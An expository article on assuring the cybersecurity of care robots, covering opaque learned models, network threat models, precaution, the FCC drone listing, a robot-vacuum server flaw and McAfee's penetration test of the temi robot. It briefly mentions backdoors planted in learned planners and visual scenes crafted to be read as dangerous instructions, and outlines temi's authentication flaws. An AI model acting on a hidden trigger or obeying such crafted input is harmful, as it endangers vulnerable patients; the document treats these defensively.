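# Assuring the cybersecurity of care robots whose inner workings are poorly understood

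## Care robots, opacity and the meaning of security assurance

A care robot assists, monitors or keeps company with people who need care, at home, in a care home or in a hospital. Unlike an ordinary appliance, it has sensors that take in information about the room and the person, a computer that processes this information, and motors that act on the result. *The Cybersecurity and the Care Robots* (Giansanti and Gulino, 2021) adopts a European definition based on this loop of sensing, processing and acting. It also counts surgical robots, which form a field of their own. The people served by other care robots are often old, ill or disabled, and many of them cannot step out of the way, unplug the robot, or tell a nurse that something looks wrong.

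### What care robots do, and how far they have spread

The simplest care robots offer telepresence. These robots, such as the temi used in care homes, carry a screen and camera on wheels so that a relative or doctor can visit remotely. Companion robots talk, play or respond to touch. Paro, a robotic baby seal from Japan, has kept people with dementia company since the 2000s, and the humanoid Pepper holds simple conversations. Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, delivers medicines and laboratory samples in hospitals in the United States. Fuji's Hug, a lifting aid used in Japanese care homes, supports a person's weight as they move between bed and wheelchair. Obi, a small table-top arm, spoon-feeds people who cannot hold cutlery. The Lokomat, used in rehabilitation clinics, straps to a patient's legs and moves them through a walking pattern above a treadmill.

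Newer machines span several of these types. According to Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026), a hospital in Nagoya tested the D1, a wheeled humanoid 129 centimetres tall from the Japanese start-up Zeals, in late August 2026. It guided visitors and cleared tables in the dining room. This was only a trial, but it suggests that makers want to replace several narrow machines with one general one.

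How common care robots are depends heavily on which devices are counted. The fullest recent figures come from Japan's health ministry, 厚生労働省, in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), which surveyed care providers from September to November 2025. Among residential and overnight services, 47.2% had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. Fewer had bathing aids (26.2%), lifting aids (15.8%), mobility aids (4.4%) or communication devices (2.9%). Only about a third of the providers answered, and keen adopters may have been more likely to respond, so these shares could be too high.

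Most of the monitoring devices are sensor systems that raise an alarm when a resident leaves the bed or falls, rather than robots in the everyday sense. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a Stanford account of research on Japanese nursing homes, groups them with companion robots, separately from transfer aids and mobility robots. For security, calling them robots does little harm, because the ministry's category consists of equipment with an outside communication link, which an attacker would look for.

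The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, compared with about 16,700 sales of medical robots (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). Growth is faster in clinics, with sales of rehabilitation and non-invasive therapy robots rising 106% that year, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025). IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that medical robot sales rose a further 19% in 2025 and that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold across all industries, though humanoids often still need a remote human operator. All these figures come from a sample of suppliers that changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one yearly report with another.

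### Three sources of opacity

A cautious buyer wants to know what a care robot will do before letting it near a resident. If the robot's program were simple enough, an engineer could work this out by reading the code. Three obstacles stand in the way, and the maker has much more power to remove some than others.

One source of opacity is the learned model. Engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line. Instead, a training procedure uses examples to adjust a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs are right. None of those numbers is a readable rule such as "stop if a person is in the way", so the maker can inspect them all and still not know how the robot will respond to a scene that training did not cover. Some recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.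 In these robots, the part that cannot be read directly determines how the robot moves in response to a request. No maker can fix this at present, because researchers can trace only some of what happens inside such networks, which is not enough to predict a controller's response to everything a bedroom might contain. Makers can, however, use an ordinary program where one would suffice, or surround the model with checks that do not depend on understanding it.

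Closed software is a more ordinary obstacle: people can read the code, but the buyer isn't allowed to. The maker can resolve this for code it owns by publishing it or showing it to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. But makers often buy parts of their robots from other companies. Zeals develops its own software for the D1 but, as Infobae reports, purchases components from American and Chinese suppliers. IFR describes service-robot companies that buy a finished arm from an industrial manufacturer and build an application around it. Bought components commonly carry firmware, the built-in software that runs a piece of hardware. The robot's maker may never have seen the source code for this firmware, and needs its suppliers' consent to disclose it.

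The remaining obstacle is that the system is spread across several owners. A modern care robot consists of a machine in a corridor, an app on a relative's phone and a service in a data centre. The care home runs the Wi-Fi, the relative may or may not look after the phone, a cloud company runs the servers, and the maker knows its own code. A learned model or a closed program inside a robot is usually called an *opaque component*. A system of this sort could contain no opaque components and still be opaque as a whole, because nobody sees every part at once. The maker can partly reduce this opacity by documenting which data go where, describing the connections between the parts and keeping logs, but it cannot inspect a relative's phone or the care home's router.

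The system as a whole also keeps changing. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian roadmap for robotics, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) point out that users can now easily update algorithms and software, and that each update alters how the system performs. A description of the system that was accurate before an update may therefore be wrong after it.

### One command, from a phone to a motor

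Suppose a woman in another town uses an app to tell the robot to look in on her mother in the bedroom. The path of that instruction shows where an attacker could get in, but only relative to a threat model, which states who might attack, what access they have and what they want. *Towards a Secure Network Architecture for Social Robots* (Donadel, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) provides a threat model for almost the same arrangement, with a patient, a robot, a remote server, and users who include family members. Its attacker is on the network and can read traffic, change it, resend it or pose as somebody else. The model excludes physical tampering, an active takeover of the server and false signals to the robot's sensors. The paper is therefore a good guide to the middle of the path but not to its ends, where some of the worst entry points lie.

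The phone sends the command with some proof that the sender is the daughter. Anyone who has stolen the phone or the password can supply that proof, and their commands will look like hers at every later step.

The command then crosses the internet twice, from phone to server and from server to robot. Donadel and colleagues list five threats on these stretches. An eavesdropper could pick up the video of the bedroom on its way back. An attacker in the middle could alter the command or the robot's sensor readings. An impostor could pose as the server, the robot or a user. An attacker could also record a genuine message and resend it later, so that old readings pass for current ones. Even where encryption hides the content, traffic patterns may reveal what the patient is doing. For the stretch between server and robot, Donadel and colleagues propose mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which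 each end must prove its identity to the other. This strongly protects against tampering and impersonation in transit, but it doesn't help with the stolen phone, because the owner's credentials are still valid.

The cloud server checks that the daughter may give this order and passes it on. To keep robots light and cheap, Donadel and colleagues assume that the server also runs the main decision-making, including any learned model, and sends the robot finished control commands. An intruder who controlled this server could command every robot connected to it, even if every connection were properly encrypted. Their design does limit what a breach would reveal about patients, since the server stores only encrypted records under pseudonyms. But they assume that the server may inspect the data it handles but will still follow the rules, so their analysis doesn't cover a server that sends hostile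 commands.

The robot's own computer, with its operating system and firmware, comes next. Giansanti and Gulino group attacks on care robots by whether they target hardware, firmware or communications. They note that upgrades and maintenance are mostly done over the internet, which exposes the operating system to malicious programs. A person who can install software on this computer no longer needs a command from the daughter or anyone else.

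The planner, the program that turns "go to the bedroom" into a route around the furniture, takes in the map and the camera images. If the robot uses a learned model here, an attacker may not have to break into anything, because a carefully made object in front of the camera could be enough to produce a wrong output. Training could also have left a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. A network threat model leaves out both possibilities, and encryption prevents neither, because the camera image and the model are both genuine.

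Last, the motor controllers turn the route into wheel speeds and joint movements. In many robots they execute any well-formed message that arrives over the internal wiring, without verifying its source. This is the final point at which a check could stop a bad movement.

### Safety, security and bodily harm

Safety is protection from accidents, while security is protection from an opponent who adapts. A care robot can fail at safety without an attacker. In research on Japanese nursing homes, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found an association between mobility robots and more falls, and they suggest that problems can arise when frail residents use new devices to become more mobile. Better training for staff and residents, or a better handrail, might reduce these falls, and the hazard would not adapt to those measures as an attacker would.

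An attacker can respond to a system's defences, which undermines the probability calculations that much safety engineering relies on. Devitt and colleagues describe an approach that has been standard in machine control for around 25 years, in which designers add redundant controls with fault detection as the risk rises. If two obstacle sensors each miss a person once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both will miss together once in a million times, which may well be acceptable. But if an attacker alters the one program to which both sensors report, the failures are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Rare inputs raise the same problem. A scene that confuses a planner once in ten million frames adds very little to the accident rate, but an attacker who discovers it can present it every time. A long accident-free record is therefore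 valuable, but it is weak evidence of security.

Security is said to be inseparable from safety because a cyberattack on a care robot can injure the patient. Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, which is selling policies for users of the D1, is worried about harm to people or property and data leaks from cyberattacks, according to Infobae. Physical harm is a security concern as well as a safety one, since an attacker's false command can make the motors that lift a resident drop them, just as a faulty command can. Giansanti and Gulino add psychological injury, because a patient may have become attached to a companion robot that somebody else can reprogram.

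Even a device with no moving parts can cause harm if it is attacked. Of the 2,705 Japanese care services in the survey by 厚生労働省 that were using monitoring devices, 35.8% had cut the frequency of their scheduled night rounds, and 20.0% made no scheduled rounds for residents who needed night visits, but went to individual rooms when, for instance, a sensor reacted. In a home without scheduled rounds, an attacker who replayed the previous day's quiet readings would commit what is classed as a breach of data integrity, and could leave a resident lying on the floor until morning.

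### Precaution, testing, verification, certification

Devitt and colleagues define the assurance of a system as "justified confidence" that it will perform reliably and robustly. For security, that confidence is justified only if it rests on evidence that other people can check and holds up against someone trying to prove it wrong. Care providers, makers and regulators have four main ways to act when a machine's security is in doubt.

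Precaution means restricting something because serious harm is possible, before anyone knows how likely the harm is. A care home takes a precaution when it keeps a robot off the internet, out of bedrooms or out of the building. Robotics has long relied on a form of precaution, fencing machines off from people, but a robot that feeds or lifts someone has to work within reach of them.

Testing means running the system and recording what it does. The typical security test is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in to find vulnerabilities. These are weaknesses that could let an attacker read data, change it or take control of the system.

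Verification means checking a system against a precise statement of what it should do. Its strictest form, formal verification, is a mathematical proof that the system's code, or a model of the system, satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers.

Certification is a written statement by an assessor that a product or process meets a named set of requirements. It usually draws on the results of testing or verification and presents them in a form that a buyer without technical knowledge can use. Devitt and colleagues doubt that traditional certification can keep up with frequent updates, because it takes substantial time. They suggest automated checks that would run continuously after the sale.

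Opacity limits some of these four methods more than others. One can ban a robot without understanding it, but a ban yields no knowledge of the machine. One can also test a robot without reading its code, but the test covers only what the testers thought to try. A proof covers every case in its model, but it requires a readable description of the system, which a learned planner does not readily provide. A certificate can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it. A manager deciding whether a robot may enter a resident's room at night therefore has to judge which of these methods, alone or in combination, gives grounds for confidence in a robot whose inner workings are opaque.

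## Restricting robots before the risk is known: the precautionary principle

A care home can appeal to the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental and health policy, to keep an unfamiliar robot out of the bedrooms, and a government can appeal to it to keep a whole class of machines off the market. The principle has a weak form and a strong form, which place very different requirements on the people who build and buy robots.

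### Weak and strong precaution

In its weak form, the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, which the European Commission quotes in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one argument against acting but does not specify what to do.

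Under the strong form, the maker has to show that a product is safe before anyone may sell it. The Commission describes this as reversing the burden of proof, so that the law treats a product as dangerous "unless and until businesses do the scientific work necessary" to demonstrate its safety. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's own summary, consumers usually have to demonstrate the danger, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, the Commission allows the reversal case by case but says this "cannot be made a general rule".

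The Commission also attaches conditions to any precaution. Officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. The measure should be proportionate, consistent with what they have done in similar cases, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should revise it as evidence arrives, and they may make somebody responsible for producing that evidence. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but warns that a ban is not always proportionate. On this account, a precaution makes sense only while somebody is trying to find out more.

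The European Parliament brought the precautionary principle to robotics in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robots. A code of conduct annexed to the resolution asks engineers to anticipate the safety effects of their research and to take precautions in proportion to the level of protection, while still encouraging progress. This is much closer to the weak form of the principle than to the strong one. The resolution also defines a "smart robot", but Gallese Nobile (2023), in *Regulating Smart Robots and Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, shows that the definition is loose enough to include a toy duck that turns away from obstacles, wakes itself on a timer and changes its song with the light, even if the duck has no software. This matters because a regulator without evidence about individual machines has to restrict them by category, and a loose definition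 can lead it to restrict harmless machines too.

Wolter Pieters and André van Cleeff argued in *The Precautionary Principle in a World of Digital Dependencies* (2009) for applying the principle to information systems, whose owners depend on one another in ways that are hard to foresee. A care robot that relies on a relative's phone, a care home's Wi-Fi and a company's servers is such a system. Toxicologists who study a pesticide for ten years end up less uncertain about it, but evidence about a robot's security goes out of date, because attackers adapt to new findings and any software update can introduce a new vulnerability. A precaution meant to last until the science was complete might therefore never end.

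### The risks that precaution carries

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids every option. Bans also create risks, so a rule against taking unproven risks would forbid them too. He thinks people miss this because they focus on the vivid danger and overlook the dangers of the alternative. For example, people would hear about a hijacked lifting robot in the news, but probably not about a resident who fell at night in a room without a sensor.

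Defenders of the weak form have a good answer, since the Commission already asks officials to weigh the drawbacks of acting. Defenders of the strong form can reply that some harms are so grave or irreversible that avoiding them deserves extra weight, and Sunstein accepts a version of this for catastrophes. That reply is less helpful in a care home, because both using and restricting robots can lead to irreversible harm. A robot might drop a resident and kill them, but without one, a resident who falls might die after a night on the floor.

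A better reply is that the decision to isolate a robot can be reversed. A manager who isolates one today can connect it next year, but nobody can recall bedroom video once a stranger has copied it. This is a real reason to wait, but the delay gains nothing unless someone uses it to examine the robot.

### The American listing of foreign-made drones

The United States applied precaution to an entire class of robots on 22 December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New radio devices need FCC authorisation before they can go on sale, and products on the list cannot receive new authorisations.

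The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes the reasoning of the interagency body that asked for the listing. Its members argued that foreign-made drones could enable surveillance, data theft and destructive attacks, and that some foreign governments can compel makers to hand over images or change a drone's behaviour through a remote update. They wrote that opaque supply chains can keep the American government from checking, and that it has "no assurance" that those states will not withhold updates, tamper with particular devices or quietly degrade their performance. They cited official guidance, congressional hearings and the use of drones in war, but reported no tests of particular products. This is a nearly pure example of strong precaution, because the lack of assurance is itself the reason for the restriction.

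The same officials also had an industrial reason. They wrote that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States" so that the country has its own supply in peace and war. The European Commission worried that precaution could disguise protectionism, but these officials openly called for domestic production. Dependence on a rival's factories could well be a security problem, but a maker cannot solve it by showing that its software is sound.

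#### What the listing covers

The drone entry covers aircraft from every foreign country and components such as cameras, batteries, motors and associated software. The FCC notes that it identifies this equipment "by place of production, not by entity". A drone built in Ohio would therefore stay off the list even if its radio link were badly protected, while a well-protected Norwegian drone would be listed unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security made a specific finding in its favour. The FCC revised the list in January 2026 after one such finding by the Department of War, according to Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026).

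The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a separate part of the entry covers all communications and video surveillance equipment from two Chinese companies, DJI and Autel. DJI is the world's largest drone maker. Congress had ordered a security agency to decide within a year whether the two firms' equipment was an unacceptable risk, and the decision came two days before the deadline.

Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC’s Covered List* (2026) reports that owners may keep flying the drones they have, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised. The listing therefore did not address any vulnerabilities in those drones. The FCC has since proposed restricting some of these older models. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026) describes the July proposal, which would stop sales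 of "military-grade" foreign drones, including any with thermal imaging, and has drawn more than 3,800 comments.

#### DJI's challenge

On 20 February 2026, DJI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review an FCC ruling. DJI's *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) claims that the FCC exceeded its powers, skipped legally required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. Its *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) is more relevant to security. In it, the company says that it wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to welcome an investigation of its products, that it received no reply, and that as far as it knows no security agency has specifically investigated the products. It estimates that it could lose more than $1.5 billion in 2026. These are a litigant's claims, but the law firm Pillsbury confirms that the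 interagency determination did not name DJI and referred to it only through the section of the statute that lists it.

The government's response has so far been procedural. In the FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), its lawyers argue that the case is premature because FCC staff, not the commissioners, issued the listing and because DJI has also asked the agency to reconsider. The agency has no deadline for deciding that request. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the FCC took until May 2025 to refuse a similar request that China Unicom filed in October 2022. The court case was still running in August 2026. In November the Pentagon opposed DJI's and Autel's requests for reconsideration, according to Cole's *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (2026). After almost eleven months, the dispute had produced no published finding on whether the products are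 secure.

A parallel case shows one reason why. The Pentagon keeps its own list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military, and DJI is on it. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 another appeals court ordered a fresh look at that designation, having found no publicly stated rationale for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that everything under the heading for that claim was blacked out in the public version of the Pentagon's report. The judges rejected DJI's other arguments, and the company stays on the list for now. The classified evidence may be excellent, but a hospital, a care home or a rival maker cannot check it, so it gives them no justified confidence about any machine.

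Such restrictions also shift risk elsewhere, much as Sunstein would expect. Before the FCC acted, falling imports had already cut the supply of DJI's crop-spraying drones. Eric Ringer, founder of an American drone-software company, told AgFunderNews that two other Chinese manufacturers benefited most (*DJI appeal sets stage for legal showdown*). The FCC's broader category shuts out those manufacturers too, but it also shuts out makers in countries against which nobody has alleged anything.

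#### Ground robots and humanoids

The Covered List of December 2025 has no entry for ground robots or humanoids as a class, so it does not cover a care robot from an unlisted Chinese, Israeli or French company. But under rules that the FCC adopted in July 2026, effective 13 October, a device can become ineligible for authorisation if it contains "logic-bearing hardware" from a listed company. According to Holland & Knight, the FCC's definition covers almost any digital circuit, but the ban applies only if the finished device would also be barred had the listed company made it. A care robot with a listed company's camera module might therefore be barred. The FCC declined "at this time" to extend the rule to other companies, but left the question open.

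Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reviewed American, European and British policy on robots that learn and act with some autonomy, including those in elder-care homes. They found the existing rules insufficient. Their main remedy for the safety gap is mandatory testing and certification, a form of strong precaution.

### A flaw in a robot vacuum

In the same month that DJI sued, an engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, was building an app to drive the company's Romo robot vacuum with a games controller and found he could reach about 6,700 of the machines around the world. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he could access floor plans and live video and control the vacuums remotely, because DJI's servers did not properly check what each user was allowed to access. Azdoufal reported the flaw. DJI said it had already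 been working on a fix. It released updates, but some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. The company later paid him $30,000 but did not make clear which discovery the payment was for.

Like many telepresence robots, a Romo is a wheeled machine with a camera that maps people's homes and takes orders through its maker's cloud, though it is not a care robot. Supporters of the FCC's listing could point to this flaw. DJI told the court in April that it had been ready to demonstrate that its products "are safe in every respect", although a hobbyist had shown two months earlier that this was untrue of at least one of them.

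It is unclear whether the listing covered the Romo. The drone entry does not cover it, because the FCC defines a drone as an aircraft. The entry for DJI's communications and video surveillance equipment could cover it, since the vacuum has a camera and a network connection. DJI says that the FCC withdrew recent authorisations for fourteen of its products, nine of which are not drones, but its brief does not name them. The FCC had not published the list of affected devices either when the law firm Wiley wrote its *FCC Drone Ban Update*.

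Coverage by the listing would have made little difference to the flaw. DJI began selling vacuums in the autumn of 2025, before the listing, and refusing to authorise new models in one country does not repair a server that controls existing ones everywhere. The threat also differed from the one American officials feared, which was a foreign state that could compel the maker. DJI's servers mistakenly let in Azdoufal, a stranger whose testing of the system exposed the flaw. An American company free to build its robots anywhere could make the same mistake.

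### Precautions inside a care home

A care home cannot put companies on a restricted list, but it controls its own building. Its usual options are to give the robot a separate network, switch off the cameras, cut the link to the cloud and keep a member of staff in the room. These measures protect against different attacks, and each has a different drawback for residents.

**A separate network** keeps the robot on its own section of the home's Wi-Fi and limits what may cross the boundary. An infected office computer or visitor's phone then cannot reach the robot directly, and an intruder who takes over the robot cannot easily reach the residents' medical records. Residents lose very little, provided that the technician leaves a path open for alarms to reach the nurses. If the technician gets that path wrong, the nurses will not receive the alarms. A separate network would not have helped against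 a flaw like the Romo's, because the robot still has to connect to its maker's server, and the dangerous command arrives over that permitted connection.

Turning the **cameras off** protects what is usually the most sensitive information in the building. A physical cover is better than a software setting, since an intruder who controls the software can change the setting back. Turning the cameras off also blocks an attack on learned models described by Perlo and colleagues, in which attackers arrange a visual scene so that the robot interprets it as an instruction to do something dangerous. But a robot that navigates by camera can then no longer move safely, family video calls stop, and the robot can't use its camera to detect falls. Some homes could cover the lens only in bedrooms and bathrooms, but the camera would then miss bathroom falls, which a resident would especially want somebody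 to notice.

Running the robot with **no cloud** connection is the precaution that would have prevented remote control through the Romo's servers. It also removes the threat of an intruder commanding a whole fleet from one place. How much the robot loses depends on its design. In the architecture that Donadel and colleagues assumed, the server does most of the processing, so a robot without it would hardly function. Other robots would lose speech or remote visits and keep the rest. Isolation can also weaken security, because a robot that never goes online does not receive repairs for known vulnerabilities unless somebody installs them by hand. The American officials feared that a foreign state might withhold updates, but a robot also misses them if a home disconnects it and forgets to update it.

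Having **staff present** is the only one of these measures that acts on the movement itself, whatever caused it. A carer can see that a lifting arm is moving the wrong way and press the emergency stop. This works if the carer is close enough and the button cuts the power directly, rather than sending a request to software that the attacker may control. A carer will not notice that a robot is copying conversations if it otherwise works normally. Supervision also takes staff time, which the home was hoping to save. The burden is greatest at night, and more than a third of the Japanese services with monitoring devices had already reduced their scheduled rounds because of the devices. A robot that needs a carer beside it all night saves no staff time.

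Engineers can apply the same idea within the robot's own computer by isolating the parts that nobody can inspect. A home cannot do this, and can usually decide only how much of the outside world the robot may reach. A small calculation shows what that decision depends on.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home has one robot. The robot prevents two serious harms a year if it is connected to the internet, because it can call for help and a doctor can check in remotely, but only one if it is isolated. A successful attack is possible only on the connected robot and would cause ten serious harms. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is *p*, and there is at most one a year.

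The connected robot then prevents a net 2 − 10*p* harms a year, and the isolated robot prevents 1, so connection is better when *p* is below 10%.

| Yearly chance of attack | Connected robot, net harms prevented | Isolated robot, net harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | −2.0 | 1 |

In general, the break-even chance is the extra harm that connection prevents, divided by the harm an attack would do. If an attack caused twenty harms instead of ten, the break-even chance would fall to 5%. It would also fall to 5% if a better design let the isolated robot prevent 1.5 harms, so makers can strengthen the case for isolation by building robots that work well offline.

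Suppose now that the manager knows only that *p* is between 1% and 40%. The connected robot might do almost twice as much good as the isolated one, or it might do more harm than having no robot at all. A cautious manager would sensibly isolate it, but that could still be the wrong decision. If the true chance is 2%, isolation leads to 0.8 more serious harms to residents a year than connection would. Nothing that happens in the home will reveal the mistake, because an isolated robot looks the same as a connected one that hasn't been attacked.

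Evidence can change the decision by narrowing the range of *p*. If an assessment narrowed it to between 1% and 4%, connecting the robot would be better at every value in the range. A range of 15% to 30% would justify isolation on evidence rather than as a precaution. The manager can also estimate how much an assessment would help. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so without further evidence the manager should isolate the robot, which prevents one serious harm a year. With a perfect assessment, the manager would connect the robot if *p* were 2%, preventing 1.8 harms a year, and isolate it if *p* were 30%, preventing 1. The average is 1.4, so the assessment would prevent 0.4 more serious harms a year in that home than isolating without it. Real assessments are imperfect and would help less, but the same assessment can serve every home that uses the robot.

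The probability *p* is hard to estimate because it combines the chance that somebody tries an attack with the chance that they succeed. A tester can learn about success by attempting an attack, but the number of people who will try depends on money, spite and fashion. A manager who cannot estimate the number of attempts can assume one each year and ask whether it would succeed less than one time in ten, which is still a demanding question but one about the robot.

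The calculation also treats each home in isolation. With a server flaw like the Romo's, an attacker could reach thousands of robots at once. This would not change the expected harm to any single home, but it is much worse for a regulator than the same attacks spread over time, because ambulances and hospitals that could cope with ten casualties could not cope with ten thousand, and some people would die who might otherwise have lived. A regulator may therefore reasonably insist on a lower threshold than the manager would choose.

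### Why strong precaution still needs evidence

Strong precaution seems unable to replace assurance, because it demands the evidence that assurance supplies. If the maker must show that a robot is secure before the home may connect it, somebody has to test the robot, prove something about it, or assess how the maker built it. Similarly, the reversed burden of proof for medicines makes companies run trials, but the evidence about a medicine comes from the trials.

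However, a permanent ban needs no evidence about the particular robot, and neither does isolation when connecting the robot adds almost no benefit. If the isolated robot prevented 1.9 harms a year and the connected one 2, the break-even chance would be 1%, and few managers would pay for a study of whether the robot could safely go online. In such cases precaution can settle what to do about the robot, but it does not make the robot more secure, and a total ban would leave residents exposed to the harms that even an isolated robot prevents.

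A care home may also be wrong to believe that a robot is isolated. A robot taken off the home's Wi-Fi could still have a mobile-phone modem for the maker's technicians, or a Bluetooth link that works from the car park. A manager who relies on isolation therefore needs somebody to check for such connections. The best argument for precautions of this sort is that they let the manager rely on something a competent technician can verify, instead of on the good behaviour of a learned model, which nobody can yet verify.

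The strong form also fails if nobody is willing to examine the evidence. DJI says it offered its products for inspection and no agency accepted, which left it unable to meet its burden of proof. The standard also has to be one that makers can meet. No one can show that a robot with a learned planner is safe against every possible attack, so requiring this would in effect ban learned planners. The rule has to specify the attackers, the harms and the kind of evidence that would be enough.

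## Penetration testing a care-home robot: temi

The most direct way to learn whether an attack on a robot would succeed is to attempt it. *Call an Exorcist! My Robot's Possessed!* (2020) describes how researchers at McAfee, an American security company, attacked temi, a telepresence robot used in care homes, and found four vulnerabilities. They followed the usual stages of a penetration test: setting the scope, stating a threat model, mapping the entry points, attempting attacks, rating the severity of those that worked, disclosing the vulnerabilities to the maker and testing again after the repair.

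### Scope, threat model and entry points

In a commissioned test, the owner and the testers first agree on what the testers may attack. *Securing Remote Connectivity* (del Rio Manzanas, 2024), a master's thesis on a different telepresence robot, recommends a signed authorisation that also limits the testers' liability. The McAfee team instead bought a temi on its own initiative and contacted the maker, Robotemi, after confirming that the flaws were exploitable.

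The researchers chose temi because both businesses and families were buying it, and its use in medicine was growing just as demand for remote doctor's visits rose. The robot is a tablet on a wheeled stand about 1.2 metres tall, with three cameras and a laser scanner. Israel's defence and health ministries had picked it for COVID-19 wards, and nursing homes in South Korea were using it. McKnight's Senior Living reported that Maplewood Senior Living had introduced it into 15 communities in five US states, where residents could use it to keep in touch with family, watch religious services and consult doctors.

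The attacker in the threat model was in effect a stranger on the internet who had no account on the robot, knew at most a phone number, and wanted to see or hear through the robot or drive it.

To map the entry points, the researchers set up their temi as any customer would, scanned it for open connections and recorded its network traffic. They learned little from the traffic, most of which was encrypted. They had no source code from the maker, but a developer setting gave them full control of their own robot. They then extracted its software and reconstructed a readable version, and did the same with the phone app. Next they concentrated on video calls, because a caller can drive the robot and look through its camera. Someone beside the robot normally has to accept a call, unless the caller is its administrator or a person the administrator has authorised.

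### Four flaws in the calling system

One flaw was a hard-coded credential, a secret the maker writes into the software, so every copy contains the same one. An outsider could use it to join an ongoing call without either participant being notified. The intruder could not choose whose call to join, but with so many robots in healthcare, a random call could easily be a medical one.

Another flaw was that the system did not properly check where messages came from, so it accepted those the researchers sent from an altered copy of the phone app.

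The system also lacked authentication, or proof of a user's identity, on the channels that carry messages between phones and robots. Anyone who knew a user's phone number could intercept that user's calls. In tests this worked erratically, with the intruder sometimes becoming a silent third listener and sometimes replacing the original caller. McAfee thought a patient attacker might prefer to collect the robot's notifications, including its location, to learn a person's routine.

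The most serious flaw, which the researchers scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, was an authentication bypass. Robotemi checked who was entitled to become an owner of a robot, but an attacker needed only the phone number of any of the robot's contacts to get around the check. The attacker could then call the robot, drive it around, and watch and listen through it. The robot would not ring and its administrator would receive no warning, so to detect the intrusion somebody would have to notice the robot moving or look closely at its screen.

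In *Robot Character Analysis Reveals Trust Issues* (McKee, 2020), a summary of the work, team member Douglas McKee imagined an intruder using a temi in a hospital to learn a patient's room number and condition, or to watch a guard type in an alarm code. In a care home, the intruder could watch a resident being washed. A temi has no arms, so it could not lift and drop anyone, but an intruder could steer it into the path of a person with a walking frame.

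### Disclosure, repair and retest

The researchers reported the flaws to Robotemi on 5 March 2020 and offered a quick fix and a thorough fix for each. According to McKee, makers commonly adopt only the quick fix, but Robotemi chose the thorough one every time and had finished by 15 July. The team then repeated its tests, confirmed that the reported flaws were closed, and published on 5 August.

Waiting for the repair before publishing keeps the details from attackers but leaves owners uninformed. For five months, a care home had no public warning that a stranger might be able to drive its robot. Even Connected Living, whose technology Maplewood's robots used, learned of the problem from McAfee's announcement, it told McKnight's Senior Living.

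Maplewood's IT director, Tom Caprio, said that Robotemi had fixed the flaws before the robots arrived in Maplewood's communities, and that Maplewood had not experienced any of them. The first claim is hard to check, because the article says only that the robots arrived "earlier this year", and Robotemi did not finish the repairs until mid-July. The second is weak evidence, because the worst of the attacks gave the administrator no sign that anything had happened.

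Connected Living's chief technology officer overstated the retest's result by saying that McAfee had approved the robot's security mechanism as a "mature and reliable product". McKee claimed only that the repairs worked for the vulnerabilities the team had reported, which is what the evidence supports.

### What closed code costs the tester

Testers call their work black-box, grey-box or white-box depending on how much they know at the start. A black-box tester knows only what an outsider could find out, a grey-box tester has some inside information, and a white-box tester has full details of the system, including its source code.

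Black-box testing takes longer than white-box testing and often covers less. Del Rio Manzanas notes that a black-box tester has to do extra work to learn, at best, what a white-box tester is given on the first day. The maker of the robot in his thesis never answered his messages, so he did not test its cloud service, although the robot relied heavily on it. He also had to keep every attack reversible, because people were using the robot. He still took control of it and obtained information about the people who connected to it. But he had to abandon a method for finding privacy threats, because it required him to know how the software handled each piece of data. A black-box test can therefore establish that a robot is insecure without establishing where the bedroom video goes, which is the most obvious question for a relative to ask.

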